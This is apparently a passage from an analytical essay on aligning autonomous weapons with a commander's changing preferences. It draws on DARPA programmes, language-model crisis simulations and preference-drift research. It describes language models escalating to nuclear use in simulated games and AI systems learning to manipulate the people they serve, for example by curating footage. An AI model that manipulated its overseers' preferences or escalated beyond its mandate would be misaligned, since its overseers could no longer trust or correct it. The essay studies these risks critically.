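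Asking for reasons would help with some of this. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares AI advisers that match a person's decisions with advisers that match the person's reasoning. Participants more often chose advisers that matched their reasoning when they were reading advice, but this preference did not persist when they considered the same advisers for roles with more autonomy, on different tasks. The paper recommends assessing both the decisions and the values behind them, instead of relying on a single alignment score. Reasons seem to matter more for a drone out of contact than for an adviser, whatever people prefer, because agreement about past boats is weak evidence of how the drone will judge a new kind of boat, and nobody can check its answer.

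### In the Moment

The largest military attempt to measure and copy individual decision-makers is In the Moment, a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. It covers decisions that have no agreed right answer. When it launched the programme, DARPA (2022) said that conventional evaluation wouldn't work for such decisions because it needs an agreed answer key. The first test domain was battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. The programme's systems don't fire weapons, but *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) lists rules of engagement among the other areas where its methods could apply.

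The programme describes people by attributes, meaning tendencies that lead experts to choose differently. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, used six:

| Attribute | What someone high in it does |
| --- | --- |
| Protocol focus | Sticks to the rules even when that wastes time |
| Fairness | Treats patients alike, whatever their group or past actions |
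| Risk aversion | Accepts a somewhat worse expected result for less uncertainty |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones |
| Moral desert | Favours patients with more moral merit |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people |

Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios and labelled each answer as high or low in an attribute. A language model then received a target, such as "high fairness", and a description of what it meant. The model scored 1 if its answer's label matched the target and 0 if not. Hu and colleagues averaged the scores within each attribute and then across attributes. A model that ignores the target should score about 50% over the high and low versions together, because any answer that fits one version fails the other. Llama2-13B, the best of the four models, scored 50.6% on the low targets at first, 76.1% with the description,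 and 86.4% when the software sampled ten answers and combined them. Falcon-7B's score on the high targets fell from 60.6% to 46.5% after the same treatment.

Newer models did not clearly do better. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) gave the scenarios to four of them, which averaged between 65.7% and 75.3% with the description alone. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.0%, and one ten times its size scored 74.1%. Kaleido, a specialised model that estimates how values bear on a choice, reached 82.6%. In one scenario, a car injures a thief and a person who tried to stop him. Without alignment, a model treated the thief first because his injuries were worse, but when given a target of high moral desert, it chose the other patient.

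The test is small. The protocol focus attribute has only three scenarios, so one answer can change its score by about 17 points. The scenario writers also meant the labels to be obvious. High scores therefore show that a model can follow a description of an attribute, but not that the description fits any real medic.

Fitting a real person takes more data. Cohn and colleagues present medics with short, hard choices and represent each attribute as a probability distribution, because people don't always behave the same way. Their early analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 choices per person for each scenario. They collected fewer and smoothed the results statistically, which makes a small sample easier to work with but doesn't replace the missing answers. A commander might well prefer writing down 0.90 to judging 50 difficult boats for every kind of patrol.

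Cohn and colleagues score a match using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages two distributions and measures how far each one lies from the average. Identical distributions score 0 and, in the usual units, distributions with no overlap score 1. If a commander would attack two borderline boats in ten and the drone would attack four, the divergence is about 0.035. If the drone also attacks two in ten, the divergence falls to 0, even if it attacks two different boats. A low score therefore needs to be checked with a case-by-case comparison.

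*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes a method in which the language model doesn't make the final choice. The model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and ordinary arithmetic then selects the option closest to the person's profile. In the anchorage example, a model might rate attacking at 0.1 for caution, holding fire at 0.7 and flying closer at 0.9. If the commander's caution measures 0.85, the drone would fly closer. An inspector could check the arithmetic more easily than the ratings.

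The latest results are in undated slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The attributes had changed by then, and the team measured how far people favour patients who weren't to blame for the situation, how far they favour their own unit, how much they protect themselves, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have. Aligned systems matched their targets significantly better than unaligned ones on all four attributes. The results cover 64 military participants from a group made up mostly of combat medics. Participants trusted a system more when its choices resembled their own, but the correlations were 0.22 and 0.23, so resemblance accounts for only roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between an aligned and an unaligned system, they chose the aligned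 one 85% of the time.

That equals the programme's second-phase goal, which Kitware gives as a rise from 60% to 85%. The phase began in April 2025, extends the work to cyber security and aims at delegation with no human in the loop. But the medics had to choose between two machines, so the result doesn't show how many would rather have kept the decision themselves. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents the alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust. But trust doesn't measure quality, since a reckless commander would presumably also trust a drone that shared his recklessness.

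A second DARPA programme, *ASIMOV* (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), is more closely related to weapons. It is meant to measure both how ethically difficult a use of autonomy is and how ready a system is for it. DARPA (2024) announced seven research contracts in December 2024, but no results appear to be public yet. Such a benchmark could show that autonomy is ethically harder to use in a busy anchorage than in the open ocean, but its designers would first have to choose which values to measure.

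### Giving a language model the order

The staff can give a language model the commander's intent as a sentence, along with the rules of engagement and a description of the situation, and the model drafts one or more plans. If the ships in the anchorage sail early, a good model may infer, as a lieutenant would, that there is nothing left to guard. This kind of inference is the method's main attraction, because a doctrine statement can't make it.

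The model also has to supply whatever the order omits. The anchorage commander's intent, that no hostile craft should reach the ships before they sail, does not specify how bad it would be to sink a fishing boat. A commander could have written the same order with a ratio of 9 to 1 or 19 to 1 in mind. Any action the model takes depends on some ratio, which may come from its training.

COA-GPT, an experimental system, drafts several courses of action for military planners. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, accepts that such tools can speed up planning but warns against relying on quantitative measures to guide them. He notes that American units in Vietnam inflated their counts of enemy dead to please superiors, and that only 2 percent of American commanders in a later study considered the count a good measure of success. A poor measure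 can also distort a model's plans without any dishonesty. If developers score plans by hostile boats sunk, the model will favour plans that sink boats, even though the order is only to get the ships away safely.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe how officers at the US Army War College used such a tool, based on GPT-4o, in July 2025. In a planning game, the tool's first proposal looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took half an hour to notice, and one still defended the plan by saying the machine had approved it. In a separate exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack, students ended up with a policy far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. Neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan, which the facilitator considered essential. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative models can't reason about the unprecedented at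 all. Their evidence, which they call anecdotal, is too weak to support this, because it comes from one older model and the students missed Taiwan too.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models in charge of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action had been changed.

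Claude crossed the threshold that Payne sets for tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program had escalated a less extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

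Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. Without one, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, and its median peak was 175 on a scale that runs up to 1,000. With one, it won six of eight games and its median peak was 900. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the design can't fully separate the two causes. The finding still matters for the anchorage, where the order contains a deadline. Testing a model with eleven hours left would reveal little about how it would behave at 19:55 with a boat getting through.

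Payne's games had no human players, so for a comparison with experts he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues. In that study, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, ran informal experiments with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and found that even models aware of the risk of escalation could spiral towards conflict. These studies and the War College exercise all suggest that models are too aggressive. But newer versions of the models now exist, Mazarr calls his own evidence anecdotal, and a simulated president deciding on nuclear war faces a very different task from a drone observing a small boat.

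### The commander's preferences or the model's own

A model that behaves aggressively may be following its instructions. Payne attributes a distinct strategic personality to each model he tested, and he calls Gemini "the madman". But the briefing described one of the two states' leaders as unpredictable. When Claude played that leader against a copy of itself, it also wrote that its unpredictable reputation would keep the other side guessing. Some of the personality therefore came from the role. Differences between the models are better evidence of their own tendencies. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled on 72 to 75% of turns, while Gemini did so on only 50%.

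A cleaner test changes only the stated preference. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) reports such a test for emergency triage. Researchers ask a model how likely a patient is to need emergency care and, in a separate conversation, what it recommends. From the two sets of answers, they can work out how much worse the model treats a missed emergency than an unnecessary referral. They do this first with no stated priorities, then with prompts that say in plain language how bad one error is relative to the other, using seven different ratios.

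The same test would work for the drone. Suppose the order sets the ratio at 9 to 1, but the model recommends attacking every contact it rates above 0.75. By the threshold formula, 0.75 corresponds to a ratio of 3 to 1. If the threshold stays at 0.75 when the order changes the ratio to 19 to 1, the order isn't controlling it. Reading the model's explanations would be a poor substitute for this test, because a model can describe the commander's priorities persuasively and still make recommendations that don't follow them.

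*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* also considers applying the threshold outside the model. The model would supply only the probability, and ordinary code would compare it with 0.90. This seems better for any preference that a commander can state as a number, because the model cannot substitute a different ratio. But it gives up much of the flexibility that made the language model attractive, including the ability to detect that the ships have gone.

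Even a model that has learned how its commander weighs outcomes may fail to stay within the limits of its task. A drone with that fault might attack a contact outside its patrol area.

### Whose choices to learn from

DARPA (2023) defines difficult decisions partly as those on which trusted decision-makers disagree. Suppose two experienced officers each judge the same hundred boats. One attacks above 0.80 and the other above 0.95, and both are perfectly consistent. If an engineer pools their answers, half of the choices between 0.80 and 0.95 are attacks and half are not. A program that assumes a single decision-maker will treat this disagreement as noise and infer one inconsistent officer with a threshold somewhere in between.

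Averaging the two officers' preferences openly is more honest but still arbitrary. Their thresholds average 0.875. Their loss ratios, 4 and 19, average 11.5, which gives a threshold of 0.92. A drone would attack a boat rated at 0.90 under the first threshold but hold fire under the second. Neither officer has a reason to prefer one averaging method over the other, apart from its result.

The In the Moment program avoids averaging by fitting the system to one person, ideally the one who is delegating. That suits a military chain of command, where one commander answers for the decision. But the same drone could treat the same boat differently after a change of watch, unless the new commander agreed to keep the previous commander's profile. Human officers already differ in this way, and armies tolerate the differences within limits set by law and orders.

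Those limits can't come from the same data. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which proposes ways for AI systems to serve people with different values, says somebody has to decide which attributes a system may follow, a decision that can be subjective. The four attributes in McVay and colleagues' slides include favouring one's own unit. A system can learn this preference quite accurately from a medic, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. An officer's choices about boats could likewise reveal a lower threshold for crews of one nationality. The more closely a drone is fitted to those choices, the more faithfully it would reproduce that bias, so somebody has to look for such patterns and prohibit them before the drone takes off.

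## Why a stored rule stops matching what the commander wants

A drone can match its commander's preferences perfectly at 07:00 and still do something the commander doesn't want at 18:30. Kenneth Payne, who later ran the simulated nuclear crises, argued in 2015 that commanders often discover what they want, and how hard they will fight for it, only as events unfold. When that happens, an intent fixed beforehand is an unreliable guide. Payne developed this argument in a 2016 paper with Kareem Ayoub.

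Payne's *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* starts from a familiar complaint in the British army about the "long screwdriver", a distant superior who uses modern communications to meddle in tactics. Payne expects autonomous weapons to cause the opposite trouble. They act too fast for a superior to supervise, and a radio link slows them down and gives the enemy something to attack. The commander therefore has to decide in advance how hard the machine should fight, what resources it may use up, and how much violence a goal is worth. A goal of "victory" doesn't settle these questions, because what counts as victory depends on the person and the situation. If the commander discovers the real answers only during the fighting and can't pass them on in time, the weapon keeps acting on the old ones.

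Payne calls this "the problem of revealed preferences", which could mean two things. The commander may already have a firm view about the risk of killing a fishing crew but be unable to put it into numbers until a real boat appears, in which case practice choices about hard cases would help. Or the commander may form a view only on seeing the boat, in which case questioning at 07:00 could not uncover it.

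Payne's best evidence is historical, and he offers no experiment that would separate the two. Payne (2018) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Survival*, that theorists in the 1950s and 1960s worked out controlled, "rational" ways to use nuclear force. When crises came, leaders such as Kennedy acted deliberately, but not much like the theorists' models. He also describes a psychological tendency that could change a commander's weights during a battle. People value what they hold more than what they are trying to gain, and they gamble more when they are losing. A commander who has just lost one ship may try to save the next by taking risks that seemed absurd that morning.

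People also deal with hard moral choices by fudging them in the moment and deciding afterwards which norm applied. Payne points out that someone writing rules of engagement for a machine can't do this, because the rules have to be definite before the case arises.

The argument is weaker for small tactical decisions than for large ones. Payne accepted in 2015 that preset limits might be enough to make a weapon perform as its commander wished. In a 2021 podcast for the Carnegie Council, he placed questions such as "What do I want, even?" at the strategic level, where he expected people to stay involved while machines took over more of the tactics. He thought there had to be a line between the two levels but said it wasn't clear where. Goals that emerge during the day hardly affect whether to shoot down an incoming missile, but they may well affect whether to sink an unlit boat near a fishing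 port.

### Five causes of mismatch

A commander's change of mind is only one reason why a stored rule may produce an unwanted result.

| Cause | In the anchorage | What would correct it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification gap | A boat approaches while firing distress flares, and no condition mentions flares | Add the case, and choose a safe default for cases nobody has thought of |
| New information | The fishing fleet has put to sea, so an unlit boat is less likely to be hostile | Update the estimate and leave the weights alone |
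| Changed stakes | Evacuees board one of the ships | Recalculate the weights from what is now at risk |
| Preference change | The facts are the same, but the commander has become less willing to risk killing a harmless crew | Ask the commander again |
| New commander or government | An officer with other priorities takes over at 17:00 | Have the successor adopt, change or cancel the rule |

Changing the threshold when the estimate is wrong can do harm. Suppose the drone puts the probability that a fishing boat is hostile at 0.92, when it should be 0.70, because it doesn't know the fishing fleet is out. Somebody raises the threshold to 0.95, and the drone spares the boat. The next evening the fleet stays in port, and a boat correctly rated at 0.93 gets through to the ships. Correcting the estimate instead would have led to the right decision on both evenings.

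Changed stakes and preference change are easy to confuse because both alter the weights. Suppose the commander counts losing a ship as 1 and losing each passenger as another 0.1. With no passengers aboard, the loss from sparing a hostile boat is B = 1. With 490 evacuees aboard, it is 1 + 490 × 0.1 = 50, although the commander values each passenger exactly as before. If the specification includes the 0.1 and the drone receives a passenger count, its software can recalculate B. If the specification contains only the finished threshold, nobody can tell how many passengers it was based on. Either way, no sensor will detect it if the commander later decides to count each passenger as 0.2.

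A change of commander raises a question of authority as well as one of values. Even a new officer who gives every consideration the same weight as the old one did has not yet agreed to take responsibility for an attack made under the stored rule. The same is true of a new government that inherits weapons already on patrol, and that government may have won election by promising to end the war.

### A boat rated at 0.40

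The harm from outdated weights depends on which way the weights have changed. The cautious commander's weights of 20 to 1 put the threshold at about 0.952. At 16:30, after the radio has failed, the 490 evacuees go aboard. This raises B to 50, so the commander would now want a threshold of about 0.286. At 18:30 the drone detects a boat and rates it at 0.40.

Attacking has an expected loss of 0.60 × 20 = 12. Under the morning's weights, holding fire has an expected loss of 0.40 × 1 = 0.4, so the drone holds fire. Under the evening's weights, holding fire has an expected loss of 0.40 × 50 = 20, so the commander would attack. The drone still holds fire, and under the evening's weights its expected loss is 8 higher than if it attacked.

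If the order of events is reversed, the evacuees are aboard at 07:00, so the drone takes off with a threshold of 0.286. They go ashore at 16:30, and B falls back to 1. The drone attacks the boat at 18:30, for an expected loss of 12, which is 11.6 more than the expected loss of 0.4 from holding fire. If the estimate of 0.40 is accurate, six out of ten such attacks hit people who posed no threat.

The unwanted attack is the worse error for two further reasons. The ships may have other defences against a boat that the drone spares, but nothing can undo an attack. The legal duty to verify targets also weighs against the attack, and it may require the drone to hold back in the first case even though its rule is outdated. A fixed minimum of, say, 0.80 for any attack would prevent the unwanted attack in the second case, even if nobody told the drone that the evacuees had left.

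### Outdated facts about a target

Old data can lead to an attack that nobody wanted, even if everyone's preferences stay the same. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that formerly belonged to a military compound, but a wall now separated the two, and the school made no secret of what it was. An internal Pentagon inquiry found that faulty intelligence, dated imagery and heavy dependence on AI contributed to the strike, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

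Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had expected their targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data, and Bloomberg reported no evidence that the software was at fault. The order for an overwhelming air assault had also left less time to finalise targets, and US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

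These findings come from officials whom Bloomberg did not name. As of mid-October, the Pentagon had not released the full report and maintained that the investigation was continuing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A separate UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

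Neither account describes an autonomous weapon choosing the school, but a drone with a stored target list would have the same weakness. Changing the drone's weights would not correct an outdated entry, so someone would have to check whether each entry was still accurate.

### Gaps and incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions for an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. In economic theory, the ideal contract specifies what the worker will receive for every action in every possible situation. This complete contingent contract would align the worker's interests perfectly with the employer's, but people can almost never write one.

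People who write contracts may fail to imagine a situation, or decide that thinking through and drafting another clause isn't worth the effort. Some conditions are impossible to describe unambiguously, and others are impossible for a court to verify. Even a contract that looks complete may have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

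The same difficulties affect reward functions. When OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, the program circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In the anchorage, a commander may not think of distress flares, may run out of time before take-off, or may want the drone to respond to hostile intent, which no sensor can measure directly.

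Adding rules can also make a specification worse. In economists' models, rewarding a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from one that isn't. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on creative problem-solving. If engineers reward the drone for classifying contacts quickly, it may spend less time looking for flares or people on deck. A weaker reward for speed might therefore produce better behaviour overall.

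Parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate when they have better information, or to let a court settle the gaps. A commander could likewise leave out any rule about ferries until the evening timetable arrives, but this works only if the drone can receive the rule then. After 16:00 the commander still has the right to decide, which economists call formal authority, but has lost real authority, the ability to put a decision into effect.

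Human workers usually cope with gaps in their contracts because the contracts have implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker paid for every box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job, or feeling guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. A lieutenant would read a similar implied term into her orders if the approaching boat were firing distress flares.

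Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the machine's own reward function. They don't recommend just storing a community's norms in the machine, which would need to work out which norms apply, as a person does. Whether breaking the vase matters, for example, depends on the circumstances. People may not care if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

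This is a good explanation of why gaps persist, but the comparison with employment has limits. Implied terms work partly because workers expect penalties for ignoring them. Fines and shame don't deter a drone, so the penalties would have to fall on the people who write and approve its rules. Language models can infer some unstated terms, which makes part of the proposal more practical than it was in 2018. But a model that infers the right term about flares may infer a wrong one about something else.

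### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's rules had a different kind of gap, because their description of a target fitted too many things. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary, its board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado on 23 March 2003 found that the battery's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered the many types found around the world instead of the threat in Iraq. The battery was also operating without its full communications equipment, which was still in transit, and its crew had about a minute to decide.

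On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had again misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile.

In January 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war in Iraq. Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles there, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

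A calculation with invented error rates shows why those numbers matter. Suppose the software recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. In a war with 900 missiles and 410 flights, it would raise about 891 correct alarms and almost no false ones. In a war with nine missiles and 41,000 flights, it would raise about nine correct alarms and four false ones, so an alarm would be right only about 69% of the time. An operator could reasonably trust every alarm in the first war, but doing so in the second would be reckless, even though the software and its error rates are the same.

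The inquiries therefore describe both a specification gap and an estimate that didn't suit the conditions. The commanders' preferences didn't need correcting, because no coalition commander wanted to shoot down a Tornado.

### How many civilian deaths a commander may accept

Armies rarely publish anything like the weights of 9 and 1, but some set a similar number, which is how many civilian deaths a commander may expect from a strike before someone more senior has to approve it. The American military has called this the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A strike below it must still pass the proportionality test.

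The New York Times reported in July 2003 that air commanders in the invasion of Iraq had needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. In the later campaign against Islamic State, the limit was lower but rose over time. USA Today reported in April 2016 that the Pentagon had given commanders more authority since the previous autumn, and that strikes in several areas could now risk 10 civilian deaths. Before then, the Pentagon had accepted civilian deaths only in limited cases.

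The fastest reported change came in Israel. "Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians" (New York Times, December 2024) describes an order that the Israeli military issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked. It allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike on a wide range of militants and military sites. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more. In early November, according to the same report, the military halved the 20-civilian limit for strikes on lower-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

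The magazine +972 had already published similar figures in April 2024. Its unnamed intelligence sources said that officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant and, in some cases, more than 100 to kill a senior commander. The Israeli military denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said its procedures required each target to be assessed individually. It told the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods.

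Suppose a weapon that stores such a number has lost contact and, on the afternoon of 7 October, finds a target where a strike is estimated to kill 15 civilians. With the previous day's limit of five, it would hold fire, though the new order would let an officer proceed. A weapon that took off with the October limit of 20 and still followed it in mid-November would make the opposite error, striking a lower-ranking militant when that strike now needed higher approval. The dates alone can't settle which of the two orders should prevail, because that is a moral question.

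These figures are good evidence that militaries change their tolerance for civilian deaths, and that they can do so within hours, but weaker evidence of why. The American numbers come from two wars under different presidents. Israel had the same government on 6 and 7 October, but Hamas's attack changed both what Israelis knew about the threat and what they thought was at stake. A weapon given only the new number could not determine which of these had changed, and so could not determine when the number should change back.

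### A change of mind or an inconsistent choice

A commander who contradicts the stored rule may still have the same preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that researchers who align AI systems with moral preferences often rely on answers people give in a single session. If those answers are unstable, they may not reflect anything lasting. Asking the same people again over a longer period can show whether and how their preferences change.

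The choice model used to infer weights from past decisions can show how many repeated decisions are needed to detect a change in the commander's weights. Suppose the weights are still 9 to 1 and β, the measure of consistency, is 5. The commander would then attack a boat rated at 0.92 about 73% of the time and hold fire about 27%. If the weights had changed to 19 to 1, the commander would hold fire about 95% of the time. One decision to hold fire is therefore about 3.5 times as likely after the change as before it, which is weak evidence if such changes are rare. Three such decisions in a row, if independent, are about 44 times as likely after the change.

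If an engineer updates the drone after every surprising choice, its threshold will change each week for no good reason, but waiting for thirty such choices may leave the threshold wrong for a whole season. Asking the commander directly is quicker, although people can also be wrong about whether their preferences have changed.

### When the machine changes the preference

So far the commander's preferences have changed for reasons unrelated to the drone. But a system can also influence the person it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of decision-making to include this possibility.

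In the standard model, a machine takes an action *a* in a situation *s*, which leads to a new situation *s′*, and a fixed reward function *R* scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind. The machine's action can change both the situation and θ, and the score depends on which θ is used to evaluate the result. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process. θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so the model alone doesn't distinguish new information from a change in preferences.

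Suppose an anchorage commander begins the season with weights of 9 to 1. After months of reports about successful attacks, the weights have shifted to 4 to 1, which lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. For a boat rated at 0.85, holding fire has an expected loss of 0.85 under both sets of weights, while attacking has an expected loss of 1.35 under the old weights and 0.60 under the new ones, so the old weights favour holding fire and the new ones favour attacking. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every state of mind the person could reach. More data about boats can't resolve the ambiguity, because somebody has to choose which weights to use.

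That choice affects what a machine learns to do. In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If the system maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories breaks even after two steps and is ahead from the third. Influencing him is then the policy with the highest total score, so the system can learn it without any intention to manipulate him.

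Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a single irreversible action changes the person's reward function. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, influencing the person will always produce a higher total score over a long enough period. For example, if the influence loses 10 points once and then gains 0.1 points per patrol, the gains make up for the loss after 100 patrols.

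Making the system look only a short way ahead removes some of these incentives but not all of them. Clickbait raises a user's satisfaction immediately and costs trust later, so it looks best to a system that considers only the next step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgment counts:

| Objective | Which weights score the result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The person's weights at each moment | Often rewards changing the person |
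| Final | The person's weights at the end | Ignores the person's earlier objections |
| Initial | The person's weights at the start | Locks in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The weights the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on improving those weights, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's weights at each moment, as long as the machine doesn't influence them | Often permits only inaction |
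| Myopic | The person's current weights, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged | One set of weights that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the right set |
| ParetoUD | All the weights the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

The anchorage drone is closest to the initial objective, because it applies the 07:00 weights all day. Retraining it regularly might not prevent lock-in, because people may sincerely ask to stay in a state of mind that a system has kept them in.

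ParetoUD chooses the best policy that scores at least as well as doing nothing under every possible set of weights. For a single boat rated at 0.85, it would hold fire, because an attack scores worse than inaction under the old weights. Above 0.90, an attack scores better under both sets, so it would attack. This caution suits a weapon better than it suits most products, because an unwanted attack is the worse error. But if the commander's weights could also shift to 99 to 1, the drone would need a probability above 0.99 to attack, and it might never defend the ships.

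The examples are deliberately simple, and their results depend on the numbers Carroll and colleagues chose. A drone with a fixed threshold and no radio can't influence its commander during a patrol. The risk is greater for a system that learns between patrols and also selects the footage its commander sees. If its training rewards high ratings from the commander, it may learn to show the boats that turned out to be armed and leave out the doubtful ones. The commander may then come to approve of attacks they would have condemned at the start of the season.

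*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts much of this analysis but disagrees about the goal. It treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and argues that designers should include how people's judgments change in what they try to align. This is reasonable for a tutor or a therapy program, whose users want it to change them. It is harder to accept for a weapon, because a change for the worse in the commander's preferences would mostly harm the people in the boats.

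*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes another problem, in which a system's recommendations contaminate the data used to train later versions. If engineers retrain the drone on the commander's choices from the end of the season, they may record a preference that the drone's earlier reports helped to create. To detect this, they would need a baseline, such as the commander's answers from before the first patrol or the judgments of an officer who had never seen the reports.

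## When earlier instructions should override later wishes

At noon, when the drone takes off, the anchorage commander thinks that hitting a harmless boat is nine times as bad as letting a hostile one through. By dusk, with no new facts about the boat, the commander would say it is 19 times as bad. If the boat has a 0.92 probability of being hostile, the drone should attack under the noon ratio but hold fire under the dusk ratio, so somebody has to decide which ratio it should use.

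In armies, a new order normally replaces an old one, and an officer who changes an order doesn't have to prove that the earlier judgment was wrong. This is a sensible default because a commander usually knows more by the time of the later order. Letting the earlier order override the later one therefore requires a particular reason to distrust the commander's later judgment, or to prevent the commander from acting on it.

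### The case for the earlier self

One such reason is time inconsistency, in which a person plans a later choice but no longer wants to make it when the time comes. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that it can result just from how people discount the future. Suppose the commander can scare off a doubtful boat at once, which is worth 6, or watch it for another hour and learn who sent it, which is worth 10. Suppose also that the commander divides each benefit's value by one plus the number of hours until it arrives, a formula psychologists later used to describe impatience. At 07:00, scaring off a boat at 18:30 is worth 6 / 12.5 = 0.48 and watching it is worth 10 / 13.5 = 0.74, so the commander plans to watch. At 18:30, scaring it off is worth 6 and watching it is worth 10 / 2 = 5, so the commander abandons the plan. If each hour of delay reduced a benefit's value by the same percentage,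 the preference would never reverse. Strotz thought that people who expected such reversals could commit themselves in advance or choose a plan they would actually follow.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, describes a version of this problem that doesn't depend on impatience. A government doesn't want houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the money. Builders foresee this and build. The government's values never change and each of its decisions is reasonable at the time, yet it would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind. Similarly, a hostile planner who expects the anchorage commander to relent whenever a boat looks like a fishing boat will disguise his boats. A drone that ignored appearances would make the disguise useless,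 but it would also put real fishermen at greater risk.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up options can strengthen one's position. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it will stand and fight. In later essays he considered people who try to bind themselves against their own future wishes, such as a woman who asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during labour and then demands it when the time comes. Schelling found no general rule for deciding which request the doctor should obey.

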